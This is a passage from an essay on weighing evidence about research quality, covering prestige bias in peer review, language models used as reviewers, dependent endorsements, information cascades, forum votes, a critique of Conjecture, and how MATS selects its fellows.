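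The measure of quality is another weakness. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only loosely, with a correlation of 0.38, so the average of their ratings was about 45% noise. If papers from top companies really were better, adjusting for this measure would remove only a little over half of the difference, and the rest would look like favouritism. Some of the multiplier of 2.10 could therefore reflect quality that the blind reviewers missed.

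### One manuscript and a Nobel laureate

In a finance experiment published in 2022, researchers tested the effect of an author's name by keeping the paper the same. They invited more than 3,300 people to review a manuscript co-written by a Nobel laureate and an early-career research associate, and showed them the laureate's name, the associate's name or neither. More people agreed to review the paper when they saw the laureate's name. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the associate's name.

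Compared with the anonymous version, the laureate's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, and the associate's raised it by 17. This is the clearest evidence that names influence reviewers, because the text was the same in every version and so differences in quality could not explain the gap. However, the experiment used one paper in one field, and the difference in prestige was about as large as anyone could arrange. Most pairs of authors a funder compares will be much closer in prestige.

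Other experiments have found smaller effects. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled studies are scarce, usually cover a single journal or conference, and can contradict one another. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes a conference where some reviewers saw the names on submissions and others scored the same submissions without them. Hiding the names narrowed the gap in scores between top-20 universities and the rest, but significantly narrowed the gap in acceptances only when the conference accepted a small share of submissions. A small change in score matters more when the bar is high, because many good papers then fall just above or below it, where reviewers judge quality least reliably.

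### What a swayed verdict is worth

Suppose that reviewers who can't see the names accept half of the sound papers and a tenth of the unsound ones. An acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 5. The laureate's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a rejection by about 3.1 compared with the anonymous version, and the associate's name roughly halved them. Applying those multipliers to sound and unsound papers alike gives:

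| Name on the paper | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 5.0 |
| Famous | 76% | 26% | 3.0 |
| Unknown | 33% | 5% | 6.3 |

When reviewers can see who wrote a paper, their acceptance of a famous author's work is weaker evidence that it is sound than acceptance under blind review, because a famous name leads them to accept more unsound papers. Acceptance is stronger evidence than under blind review if the author is unknown.

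Suppose that fame is evidence of soundness, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and that one paper in five is sound. A funder who treats a famous name and an acceptance as separate pieces of evidence might multiply 2 by 5 and conclude that the paper has a 71% chance of being sound. This counts part of the name's effect twice. The correct product is 2 × 3, which gives 60%. The acceptance is still informative, since the name alone would have given 33%.

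Reviewers' agreement with one another can mislead her in the same way. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which hiding authors' names reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped and made reviewers disagree more. When reviewers can all see a famous name, three favourable reviews may partly be three reactions to that name, so the increase in disagreement isn't necessarily an argument against blinding.

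### The case for letting reviewers use the name

A reviewer with two hours to review a difficult paper could reply that the authors' names are useful evidence and that ignoring them would be foolish. The shrinkage formula supports this. If her reading is noisy, her best estimate of the paper's quality should lean towards the average of the authors' other work, provided she knows that average. She also can't watch the authors run their experiments, so a record of careful work is some reason to believe they ran these carefully.

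Howell and colleagues answer a version of this argument in their study of language models as reviewers. They gave the model identical manuscripts with different affiliations, and argue that the affiliation therefore carried no information about the work. This doesn't quite follow, because two identical texts can report experiments of very different quality, and a reader who can't check the experiments may reasonably trust one laboratory more. Testing identical texts shows that the affiliation changed the verdict, but not whether it made the verdict more accurate.

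Testing whether authors' names help reviewers judge research requires a later measure of its quality. Pleskac, Kyung, Chapman and Urminsky had one in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 submissions to an academic conference. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under single-blind and double-blind review, partly because both were noisy. The two kinds of rating predicted later publication about equally well. Among submissions accepted as talks, neither predicted how good the talk was or how many people came. The researchers concluded that names don't improve reviewing enough to justify the risk of favouring some people over others. If names were as informative as the busy reviewer believes, single-blind ratings should have predicted publication better, especially since later editors may have seen the names too.

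Even a reviewer who gives the authors' names sensible weight may serve readers poorly. An editor who wants one best guess can let the reviewer consider the names. But a funder will see the names on the published paper anyway, and needs a specialist's opinion of the contents. The funder can factor the names into a blind verdict, but can't remove their influence from a verdict that already includes it. A blind review is therefore more useful to the funder, even if the reviewer's estimate is slightly worse.

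Blind review doesn't fully solve the problem, because reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper. In their preprint, Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when an author had at least 100 earlier publications. The easiest authors to identify are therefore those whose prestige is most likely to sway a reviewer. The funder can still ask whether a venue hides authors' names, and whether the authors had already posted the paper online under their names.

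### Language models as reviewers

Some reviewers now use language models to write or edit their reviews. Howell and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified up to about 17% of the sentences in reviews at leading computer science conferences. In 2025 the machine-learning conference ICLR gave randomly chosen reviewers a model's feedback on their drafts, and 27% of them changed their reviews in response.

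Names might matter less to a model, which has no career to advance and no friends among the authors. Howell and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They took ten recent papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and replaced the authors with invented ones. Each of 40 names appeared with each of four universities, two of them prestigious (Harvard and Stanford) and two of them little-known public universities in the same states (Bridgewater State and California State, Stanislaus). The model played an editor and then a specialist reviewer, and produced 402,500 responses in all. In a first check, it had correctly named who had written six of the ten papers, so the researchers rewrote the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

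The effects were small. When the paper listed a low-prestige university, the model's quality scores fell by 1.0% as editor and by 0.6% as reviewer. As reviewer, it recommended rejection in 7.2% of cases instead of 6.7%, or one extra rejection in 200 reviews. The drop in editor scores appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences and remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The rise in rejections is statistically fragile. Relative to men, women did somewhat worse at the low-prestige universities than at Harvard and Stanford, and that difference also remained significant after the correction.

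Showing any author at all reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate and more than three times the penalty for a low-prestige university. The estimates therefore imply that a paper from Bridgewater State still did better than an anonymous one. A bias toward Harvard can't explain this, but the model may treat a manuscript without an author as suspicious.

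The study's responses all concern ten papers, four universities and one model. Asking the same question 50 times makes the answer more precise for those ten papers but doesn't show that it holds for others. All ten had already passed review at a leading journal, which means few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect names to matter more for borderline work, which seems likely, but they didn't test it. They had no human reviewers judge the same manuscripts, so they can't say whether the model is more or less biased than people are. They cite two other audits with similar results. In one, models gave higher ratings to economics papers when the listed authors were prominent men or worked at elite institutions. In the other, nine models all favoured highly ranked institutions when reviewing machine-learning papers.

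Models don't defer to status in every academic decision. In *Need or Reputation*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could send an article, a dataset or a CV to only one of the people asking for it. When one requester was from the richer Global North and the other from the Global South, three large commercial models chose the Southern requester 75–87% of the time, but two small open models did so only 15% and 30% of the time. When the requesters differed in seniority instead, most models preferred a doctoral candidate to a tenured professor.

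These models were deciding who needed help, not whose work was good. The choices were also somewhat artificial, because every model had granted every request in a pilot and the researchers then forced them to pick one person. One small model's answers depended heavily on who came first in the list. The study is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that all models respond to prestige in the same way. A conference that tested one model for bias would learn little about another that its reviewers might be using.

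For people who rely on reviews, reviewers using the same model may be a bigger problem than bias in the model. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, in which reviews written entirely by models gave ratings too similar to distinguish good papers from bad. Reviews that people wrote with a model's help were more lenient than others. If two of a paper's three reviewers consult the same model, they may repeat the same mistake, and the editor will think two specialists agreed independently. The NeurIPS committees disagreed a great deal, but when they agreed, at least different people had read the paper.

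## Endorsements, citations and votes

Unlike reviewers, who are given the paper, people who write a letter of support, cite a result or vote for a forum post may know only that others admire the work. If the funder's second applicant sends three letters instead of one, how much the extra two add depends on why the writers agree.

### When a second endorsement adds evidence

Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but Goldman used likelihood ratios to prove that a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing that his followers share it.

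Let X and Y be two people who endorse a proposal. The likelihood ratio of both endorsements together is the product of two fractions:

[P(X endorses | sound) / P(X endorses | unsound)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, sound) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, unsound)]

The first fraction measures the evidence from X's endorsement alone, and the second measures what Y's endorsement adds. If Y blindly endorses everything X endorses, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by agreeing with X 40% of the time, if that rate is the same for sound and unsound proposals. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's endorsement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the proposal is sound than when it is unsound.

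In the funder's original example, one proposal in five was sound and X's letter had a likelihood ratio of 5. Here is what different second endorsers would add:

| Second endorser | Agrees with X if sound | Agrees with X if unsound | Multiplies the odds by | Chance the proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 56% |
| Occasional follower | 40% | 40% | 1 | 56% |
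| Colleague who checks X's reasons | 80% | 40% | 2 | 71% |
| Separate reader as good as X | 50% | 10% | 5 | 86% |

Goldman described two ways for Y to be more than a reflector. Y can reach the conclusion without X, for example by running a different experiment. Or Y can listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. Goldman thought novices could often presume some independence among scientists, because scientists are supposed to criticise one another. But he rejected the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion to treat experts as independent unless there was evidence against it. Two people in the same field may have learned the same mistake from the same teacher, even if they never influenced each other.

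Barnett's *Belief Dependence* shows that endorsers can fail to be independent even if they have never met and share no teacher. In his example, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. One person, Dawn, uses an equally reliable method based on head movements. If Dawn says the chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think either sex equally likely. Anyone who knew the strut method could have predicted that all its users would agree, so their verdicts count as one. The same is largely true of three letter-writers who all judge proposals by whether the applicant has published at NeurIPS.

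Conversation between endorsers isn't always harmful, though. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticises the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's proof that experts' agreement is more reliable when they are more independent. The proof assumes that independent and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim. Dependent groups agree more often overall, so under this assumption their extra agreement must all be about false claims. If the two groups were instead equally likely to agree on a false claim, the extra agreement would all be about true claims, and the dependent group's agreement would be more reliable.

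Suppose two readers each endorse 80% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones. If they work separately, both endorse 64% of the sound proposals and 4% of the unsound ones, so a sound proposal is 16 times as likely as an unsound one to get both endorsements. If one copies the other, the figures are 80% and 20%, and the ratio falls to 4. But if talking helps them recognise the same sound proposals, they might both endorse 76% of the sound ones and still only 4% of the unsound, a ratio of 19. Wright thinks groups do best when members have different knowledge and use it to challenge one another. A funder should worry less about whether two endorsers talked than about whether either would have objected if they had seen a problem.

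### Following a well-chosen source

Coady (2006) argued in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. Alves and Posselt explain his reply in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with the example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe whatever she predicts. Even if they are bad at forecasting the weather themselves, they may be good at judging forecasters, so their trust gives an outsider more reason to believe the forecast.

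Barnett argues that people's good opinion of the forecaster is evidence for today's forecast, but their agreement with it is not further evidence. He imagines a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answers in a logic exam after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. If you didn't know Chad's opinion of Beth, seeing him copy her would reveal it, and that opinion is evidence for her answer. If you already knew that he had vetted her, the copying would add nothing, since his opinion would count just as much if he had missed the exam.

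Suppose the funder thinks X is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful X endorses 50% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones, while a careless X endorses 30% of each. X's endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 2. Y never reads proposals, but she copies X's endorsements if she has judged X to be careful, and she judges people correctly 80% of the time. If Y also endorses the proposal, the ratio rises to 3.3. An endorsement from a second follower who had vetted X separately would raise it to 4.4. No number of followers could raise it above 5, the ratio X's endorsement would have if the funder knew that X was careful.

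Goldman's formula gives these figures too, so Coady's case doesn't refute the mathematics. An endorsement of an unsound proposal is more likely to come from a careless X, and Y is less likely to follow a careless X. Y therefore agrees with X more often about sound proposals (58%) than about unsound ones (35%), even though she has no opinion of her own about any of them. Goldman is right about gurus and about followers whose reasons for following are already known, while Coady is right about followers whose choice of source gives the listener new information. In research, a stranger's trust in an obscure mathematician is therefore quite informative, but another admirer of a famous professor adds very little because the funder already knows that people admire him.

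### Information cascades

People can become reflectors without being gullible. Two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, described how sensible people who watch one another can all stop using their own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade.

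Suppose funders decide one after another whether to back a proposal that has a 50% chance of being sound. Each forms a private opinion that is right 70% of the time. Each sees earlier funders' decisions but not their private opinions, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

If the proposal is sound, the first funder backs it 70% of the time. The second does the same if her own opinion is favourable (70%), or if it is unfavourable and the coin comes up for backing (15%). The first two decisions therefore come out as follows:

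- both back it: 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%
- both reject it: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 19.5%
- they disagree: 21%

If the first two funders disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. If both backed the proposal, the third should back it too, even if she privately thinks it is bad. Her own opinion counts against it by 7 to 3, which cancels the first funder's decision in its favour. The second decision, which may have been a coin toss, still favours it by 85 to 65, a 57% chance that the proposal is sound. The fourth funder knows that the third would have backed it whatever her private opinion, so the third decision tells the fourth nothing new, and she and everyone after her face the same calculation.

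Nearly every sequence ends in a cascade, and the share that settle on the wrong answer is 19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5), or 24.7%. If 15 funders instead voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right whenever at least eight of them were, which happens 95% of the time:

Σ (k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(15 − k) = 0.95

Fifteen people in a cascade are right 75% of the time, barely better than one person alone. A hundred people would do no better.

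This can happen to sound proposals without endorsements in the funder's field. In the model, about a quarter of sound proposals reach a point after which every funder rejects them, although 70% of those funders privately like them. Banerjee gave a more extreme example with two restaurants, A and B. If people start out thinking that A is very slightly more likely to be better, and the only person out of 100 with private evidence for A chooses first, everyone can end up eating at A even though the evidence as a whole favors B.

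Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little evidence. In the example, a funder whose opinions were right 80% of the time would trust her own negative opinion over the crowd. If the others knew how accurate she was, her rejection would make them reconsider. Learning that earlier funders hadn't read the proposal would have the same effect. Coady, who defends going by the numbers in some cases, thinks the research on cascades captures what was right in Goldman's principle.

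Real funders can ask one another for reasons, which the model rules out. A funder who says "I backed it, but only because two others had" makes her decision much more useful to the next funder. If she just announces the grant, it looks like a third favourable judgement.

### Experiments with songs and planted votes

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts ran the same music market several times to see how much popularity depends on chance. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The researchers split the others into eight groups and showed them how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

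Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. It also made success harder to predict, since different songs became popular in different groups. One song, "Lockdown", ranked 26th among people who couldn't see the counts, but first in one of the eight groups that could and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but early luck mattered a great deal for the wide range of songs in between.

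In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed people false download counts that made the least popular songs look like the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, though the best songs regained popularity over time. Researchers may have more reason to copy others' judgments, because checking a proof takes days while listening to a song takes three minutes. But they also lose more by being wrong than people downloading songs, which is a matter of taste.

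In *Social Influence Bias*, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested whether earlier votes affect later ones. They worked with a news website where users vote comments up or down, and gave a single fake vote to a random selection of about 101,000 new comments. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untouched one. Five months later, the comments given fake upvotes had scores 25% higher on average. A fake downvote had no lasting effect, because other users voted those comments back up.

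The fake votes were unrelated to the comments' quality, so herding caused the whole increase. The effect appeared in politics and business but not in economics or general news. The most important finding for anyone interpreting the scores is that readers corrected undeserved criticism but added to undeserved praise, which makes a high score easier to get by luck than a low one. An author who asks three friends to vote for a post in its first hour may therefore gain more than three votes.

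### Citations that copy other citations

Authors can copy citations too. *Read Before You Cite!* (Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury, 2003) looked for evidence of this in misprinted citations. One famous paper had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 gave a wrong volume, page or year. If each author had looked up the paper and made their own mistakes, most of these misprints would have differed from one another. But there were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common appeared 78 times. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of the people who cite a paper have read it.

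That estimate is probably too low, because someone can read a paper carefully and then copy its details from another reference list to save typing. But the misprints show that many authors found the reference in someone else's paper, and a citation count doesn't distinguish them from those who found it themselves.

Copying a reference does more damage when authors also repeat the claim. In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg traced a claim about the cause of a muscle disease through 242 papers. Of the citations to original data, 94% went to four papers whose data supported the claim and 6% to six papers whose data weakened it. A novice who followed the references from a recent article would have found many papers that agreed and almost no sign of contrary evidence.

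Citations also follow status, though perhaps less than people suspect. *Matthew* (Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang, 2014) studied scientists who won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. It compared citations to papers they had published before winning with citations to similar papers by people who hadn't won. The papers hadn't changed, so any extra citations came from the prize. The winners' old papers did gain citations, but the effect was small and soon faded. It was larger when a paper's quality was uncertain, which is when a novice would most like to rely on citation counts.

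Many authors cite a paper only for background or to disagree with it, so a thousand citations can't be a thousand separate judgements that it is right. A funder can learn more from a few of the citing papers than from the total. Another team that used the paper's method and reported that it worked on their own data would have noticed if it had failed. In Goldman's terms, they were more likely to agree if the method was sound than if it wasn't.

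### Letters and arXiv endorsements

A letter of support is a signed opinion of a particular person or work, which should make it better evidence than a citation, but it can reveal as much about the writer as about the applicant. *Letters of Recommendation* (Baxter, Brock, Hill and Rozelle, 1981) found that two letters by the same writer about different people resembled each other more than two letters by different writers about the same person. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters predicted students' later performance only weakly. They did help to predict who would finish a degree, even after allowing for grades and test scores, perhaps because a teacher sees persistence that an exam doesn't measure.

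Applicants also choose whom to ask for a letter. In the funder's example, a well-known researcher would endorse 50% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones. Suppose every applicant can ask ten such researchers, who judge independently, and submits a letter only if it is favourable. Almost all sound proposals will then come with a letter, but so will 65% of unsound ones (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). The likelihood ratio of having a letter falls from 5 to about 1.5, even though each researcher judges as carefully as before.

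The funder can undo much of this damage by choosing the referee herself. She can also ask how the applicant compares with named people the referee has supported before, because a referee who calls everyone exceptional will find that question harder to answer. If she relies on the applicant's own list, she should find out how many people declined to write a reference.

An arXiv endorsement, the most formal endorsement in AI research, confirms only that a paper belongs in its subject area. Most researchers in computer science, mathematics and physics post papers on the arXiv website before or instead of publishing in a journal, and a new author must be endorsed for a subject area before posting in it. arXiv tells endorsers that they should know the author or look at the paper, but that they needn't read it closely or check that it is correct.

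For years, many new authors qualified automatically to submit to arXiv if they had an email address from a university or research institution. Since January 2026, an institutional address has counted only if the author already has a paper on arXiv in the same area, and everyone else needs a personal endorsement from an established author. The site had been receiving many poor submissions, some written largely by language models.

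The change makes a first paper slightly better evidence that somebody in the field will vouch for its author. It also makes knowing somebody in the field more important, which puts researchers outside the usual networks at a disadvantage. It doesn't affect whether a theorem is true. An arXiv listing should hardly change the funder's mind about the second proposal.

### Peer review or forum votes

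Much AI safety research first appears on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote and comment on posts. Users with a higher reputation on these sites can cast votes that count for more. Critics of one AI Safety Camp organiser cited the votes on his posts against him.

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that forum votes are no substitute for peer review. He said that many groups have tried hard to answer the practical question of how a community should find the truth, and that nearly every academic discipline settled on peer review, which governments also rely on where they can. In his view, a small group of clever people shouldn't expect to find a better method by thinking about the question from scratch.

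He also suggested reasons why the convention might be right. Many commenters aren't experts. They can't stop a post from appearing, so its author can ignore them. If an argument in the comments runs six replies deep without a resolution, the post stands and hardly anyone reads the exchange. And members of a close community may share assumptions that no outsider has examined.

Cohen's account of how ideas gain acceptance in AI safety is close to an information cascade. Researchers read a post that makes a claim seem plausible and decide that the claim is worth investigating. Soon everyone hears that many people think it is worth investigating and concludes that it is probably true. Researchers then start work that takes it for granted. In the economists' model, people copy a decision, but here they also misread "worth investigating" as "likely to be right".

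Cohen gave his own work as an example of research that can be undervalued when judged by votes. He had published a theorem about a kind of agent that would reach human-level intelligence without trying to kill everyone. The forum post about it got 22 upvotes and one comment. The most popular comment on his essay disputed his account, but he stood by it. One neglected paper is weak evidence either way, because its author is not the best judge of how much attention it deserved.

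Defenders of the forums say that peer review is slow, and that reviewers from outside the field don't know enough to judge the work. Cohen replied that checking research takes time under any system. He added that a peer-reviewed journal had accepted his argument that, under certain conditions, advanced AI would probably cause human extinction. That one case shows that reviewers can take such claims seriously, but not how often they do.

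A stronger objection is that concern about AI would never have started if everyone had waited for peer review. Cohen distinguished between investigating a claim and accepting it. Researchers should look into unreviewed ideas that would matter if true, and funders can pay them to turn those ideas into papers, but a minister shouldn't base policy on the ideas until the papers exist. Both proposals before the funder are for investigations, so she shouldn't count the lack of a published paper heavily against either.

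Cohen's argument from convention is weaker than it looks, because thousands of journals didn't each test whether peer review worked. Many adopted it because respected journals already had, and universities and governments then rewarded papers that had been through it, so its spread could be partly a cascade. A study of some alternative to peer review would be better evidence than the convention. Cohen allowed that such a study could change the conventional view, and he expected economics journals to be interested in one.

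The structure of peer review favours it over voting for judging whether a paper is correct. Editors choose reviewers for their knowledge, and reviewers usually write their reports before seeing one another's, whereas voters choose themselves and can see the score. Even so, the most generous estimate from NeurIPS gave acceptance a likelihood ratio between 5 and 6, and nobody has a comparable figure for votes.

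The comments can be more useful than the votes. If a commenter points to a line of a proof and says it fails, the funder can ask a mathematician to check that line. Journals often keep their reports private, so she may never learn what worried the reviewers. She should read a forum thread to find specific objections and see whether the author answered them, and mostly ignore the vote total.

### Testing a critique for independence

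The 2023 series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* included a long attack on Conjecture, a company founded in London in 2021 to do alignment research for profit. The two writers published it anonymously, as "Omega", because they thought signing it would harm them professionally. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other had a non-technical background. They wrote that their criticisms should stand without appeal to their positions. They showed Conjecture a draft and published its response.

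A reader asked the critics what they meant by saying that Conjecture's staff were less expert than researchers at several other organisations. They replied that they said it mainly because they thought Conjecture's research was poor. They also wrote that the field didn't consider Conjecture a top alignment organisation. They based this on conversations with many senior researchers, a handful of whom had reviewed the post and hadn't disagreed on that point. Omega later added that the staff's limited research record was another reason for scepticism.

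The silence of many senior researchers was about Conjecture's standing in the field. They are a good source on that, since they help determine it. A reader could easily take their silence as agreement with the critics' opinion of Conjecture's research, but it doesn't show that they had read the research and thought it was bad.

Silence is also weaker evidence than agreement. Suppose a busy senior reviewer would object to a wrong statement 40% of the time and to a right one 10% of the time. Then the reviewer's silence multiplies the odds that the statement is right by only 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). If the reviewers had all heard the same things about Conjecture from one another, the second and third silences would add even less.

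Some replies questioned the proxies themselves. A researcher at another of the organisations, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said nobody should defer to him over someone at Conjecture just because of where he worked. Another commenter thought it unfair to judge a company by its early output if it was betting on a few big successes. In *Omega's Shortform*, a commenter who welcomed criticism of AI safety organisations said he disagreed "quite strongly" with this particular criticism. These replies show that informed people disagreed, though they don't show that the research was good.

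To find out how many separate judgements the critique relied on, a reader could first ask each senior researcher which of Conjecture's papers they had read, and what they had heard about the company before reading them. Someone who had read two papers and could name a flaw in one would count for much more than someone with a general impression. The critics could say whether they had read the research before or after hearing that senior people thought little of it.

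The reasons matter as well as the verdicts. If three researchers separately found the same mistake in a paper, that would be strong evidence. If one thought the work too theoretical and another thought it not theoretical enough, they probably hadn't copied each other, but at least one of them would have misidentified the problem.

Collecting new judgements would be a better test. Someone could take three pieces of Conjecture's research and three of a similar age from other organisations, remove the names, and send them to five specialists who hadn't seen the critique. Each specialist would write down a rating and the main reason for it before talking to the others. Three pieces are a small sample, and the specialists would easily recognise who wrote well-known work, but their ratings would at least be about the research.

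The critics' anonymity made the simpler checks harder. They may have felt able to publish only anonymously, and anonymity doesn't weaken an argument that the reader can judge. But a reader who can't judge the research needs to know whether the critics and the senior researchers shared an employer, a funder or a circle of friends, and outsiders couldn't tell. Such a reader had reasonable evidence that Conjecture had a poor reputation among the people Omega spoke to, and one technical researcher's opinion that its work deserved that reputation.

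## Selective programmes: what admission to MATS shows

The competitive fellowship on the second applicant's CV could well be MATS. If so, the funder knows that at least one experienced researcher picked this person from many applicants.

### How MATS chooses fellows

MATS selects fellows in three stages. All applicants first describe their background, write two essays, name two referees and take a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who pass apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Applicants for experimental work must first take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Finally, mentors read the applications to their streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they want. A matching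 procedure combines their rankings with the applicants' own.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. Roughly 600 of them reached the mentors, and about 120 received offers. These numbers come from *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned set of 31 analyses of the programme's internal data, dated 10 May 2026, which reads like advice to MATS on its next round. In the summer 2026 round, a language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and graded the others' materials before mentors chose. About 1,600 of the 2,080 people who got no offer never reached a mentor, so a rejection by MATS usually doesn't mean that an expert read the application and disliked it.

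Mentors differ in how selective they are. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, but the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Mentors also disagree about the same person. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with twelve mentors, five of whom made an offer. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, was rejected by eight of nine streams, and joined the ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team. Both applicants could have put the same line on a CV, so the funder can't use that line to tell such people apart. She can ask which mentor chose her applicant and how many people that mentor turned away.

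The applicant with the low coding score suspected that a paper written with a well-known mathematician had helped them get in. If it did, someone impressed by both the co-author and the fellowship is counting the co-author's name twice.

### How MATS chooses mentors

For winter 2024–25, 87 people offered to mentor MATS fellows. They wanted 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to admit 80 and eventually admitted 77. To choose mentors, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 took part. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy institutes and funders. Most advisers rated only the prospective mentors whose research they knew something about, and the median candidate had four ratings. MATS accepted candidates who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also took some who scored between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied, partly because it thought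 its advisers might share biases. Mentor selection has become more competitive over time. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026.

MATS calls this arrangement a chain of trust, in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose fellows and fellows often choose their projects. This is much like Goldman's chain of credentials. At first, MATS kept its advisers' names private and compared the process to anonymous peer review. A critic replied that knowing how many advisers had worked at AI companies gave outsiders almost nothing to check. MATS later published some of the names, which helps readers who already have an opinion of those people.

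The chain can also be circular. MATS quotes the head of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who is both a former fellow and a mentor. Experience of the programme probably makes someone a better mentor, but one of Nguyen's runaway echo chambers could also start this way.

### The falling acceptance rate

In a forum discussion, a MATS representative said that the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate was about 7% among people who completed every stage of the application. MATS now tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them.

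The representative mentioned the fall in the acceptance rate while arguing that the standard of fellows had risen. A critic in the same discussion argued that the fall may instead mean the selectors' job has become harder, because more people learn to look like what selectors want as a fellowship becomes a route to well-paid and prestigious jobs. The critic thought the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The representative disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved.

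The unsigned analysis doesn't support either of them. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. But mentors may grade each fellow against the others they have met recently, in which case the ratings would stay flat even if quality changed.

Part of this argument is about what MATS should select for. The representative said that more and more mentors mainly want people who can run machine-learning experiments, and expect them to learn strategy on the job. One mentor who looked around a display of fellows' projects thought a large majority were shallow. The same mentor said that fellows' careers benefit most from something they can show, even when mentors want them to spend their time thinking. The funder's second applicant wants to prove a theorem. If a mentor admitted this person to run experiments, admission is weak evidence that the proof will be good.

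### Judging promise

Admission to MATS is a prediction about a person, since mentors mostly choose people before the research exists. According to MATS, mentors look for evidence that someone can learn quickly and do strong research. Publications help, but MATS also takes undergraduates with research potential.

MATS also makes this forecast cautiously. It has said it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant", because mentors' time is scarce. Rocket and colleagues described the applicants who just missed a place as "generally quite talented".

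Even the ratings that mentors gave at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme were partly forecasts. Mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new research organisation. MATS's follow-up of the 36 fellows who stayed on for an extension in spring 2024 gives a rough check on the first figure. About five months later, three-quarters had published something, counting forum posts and code, and 57% of those had work accepted by a conference, or about 43% of the whole group. The mentors were rating what fellows could do eventually, so this doesn't prove them wrong, but saying that a fellow could publish is clearly a weaker claim than saying that they have.

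Some selection at MATS does rely on finished work. In winter 2023–24, one mentor gave 30 people a month of remote training that ended in a short research project, then kept ten of them, partly based on that project. Fellows also had to pass another selection round to join the extension. If the funder learns that a mentor chose to keep working with her applicant after three months, she should give that more weight than the original admission.

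### Whether selection predicts performance

The unsigned analysis compares fellows' application data with their mentors' later ratings. Each mentor scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, and the average of the four scores measured performance. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers a commercial coding test that many applicants took. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers the same test, education, relevant experience and, for the two later cohorts, central reviewers' scores.

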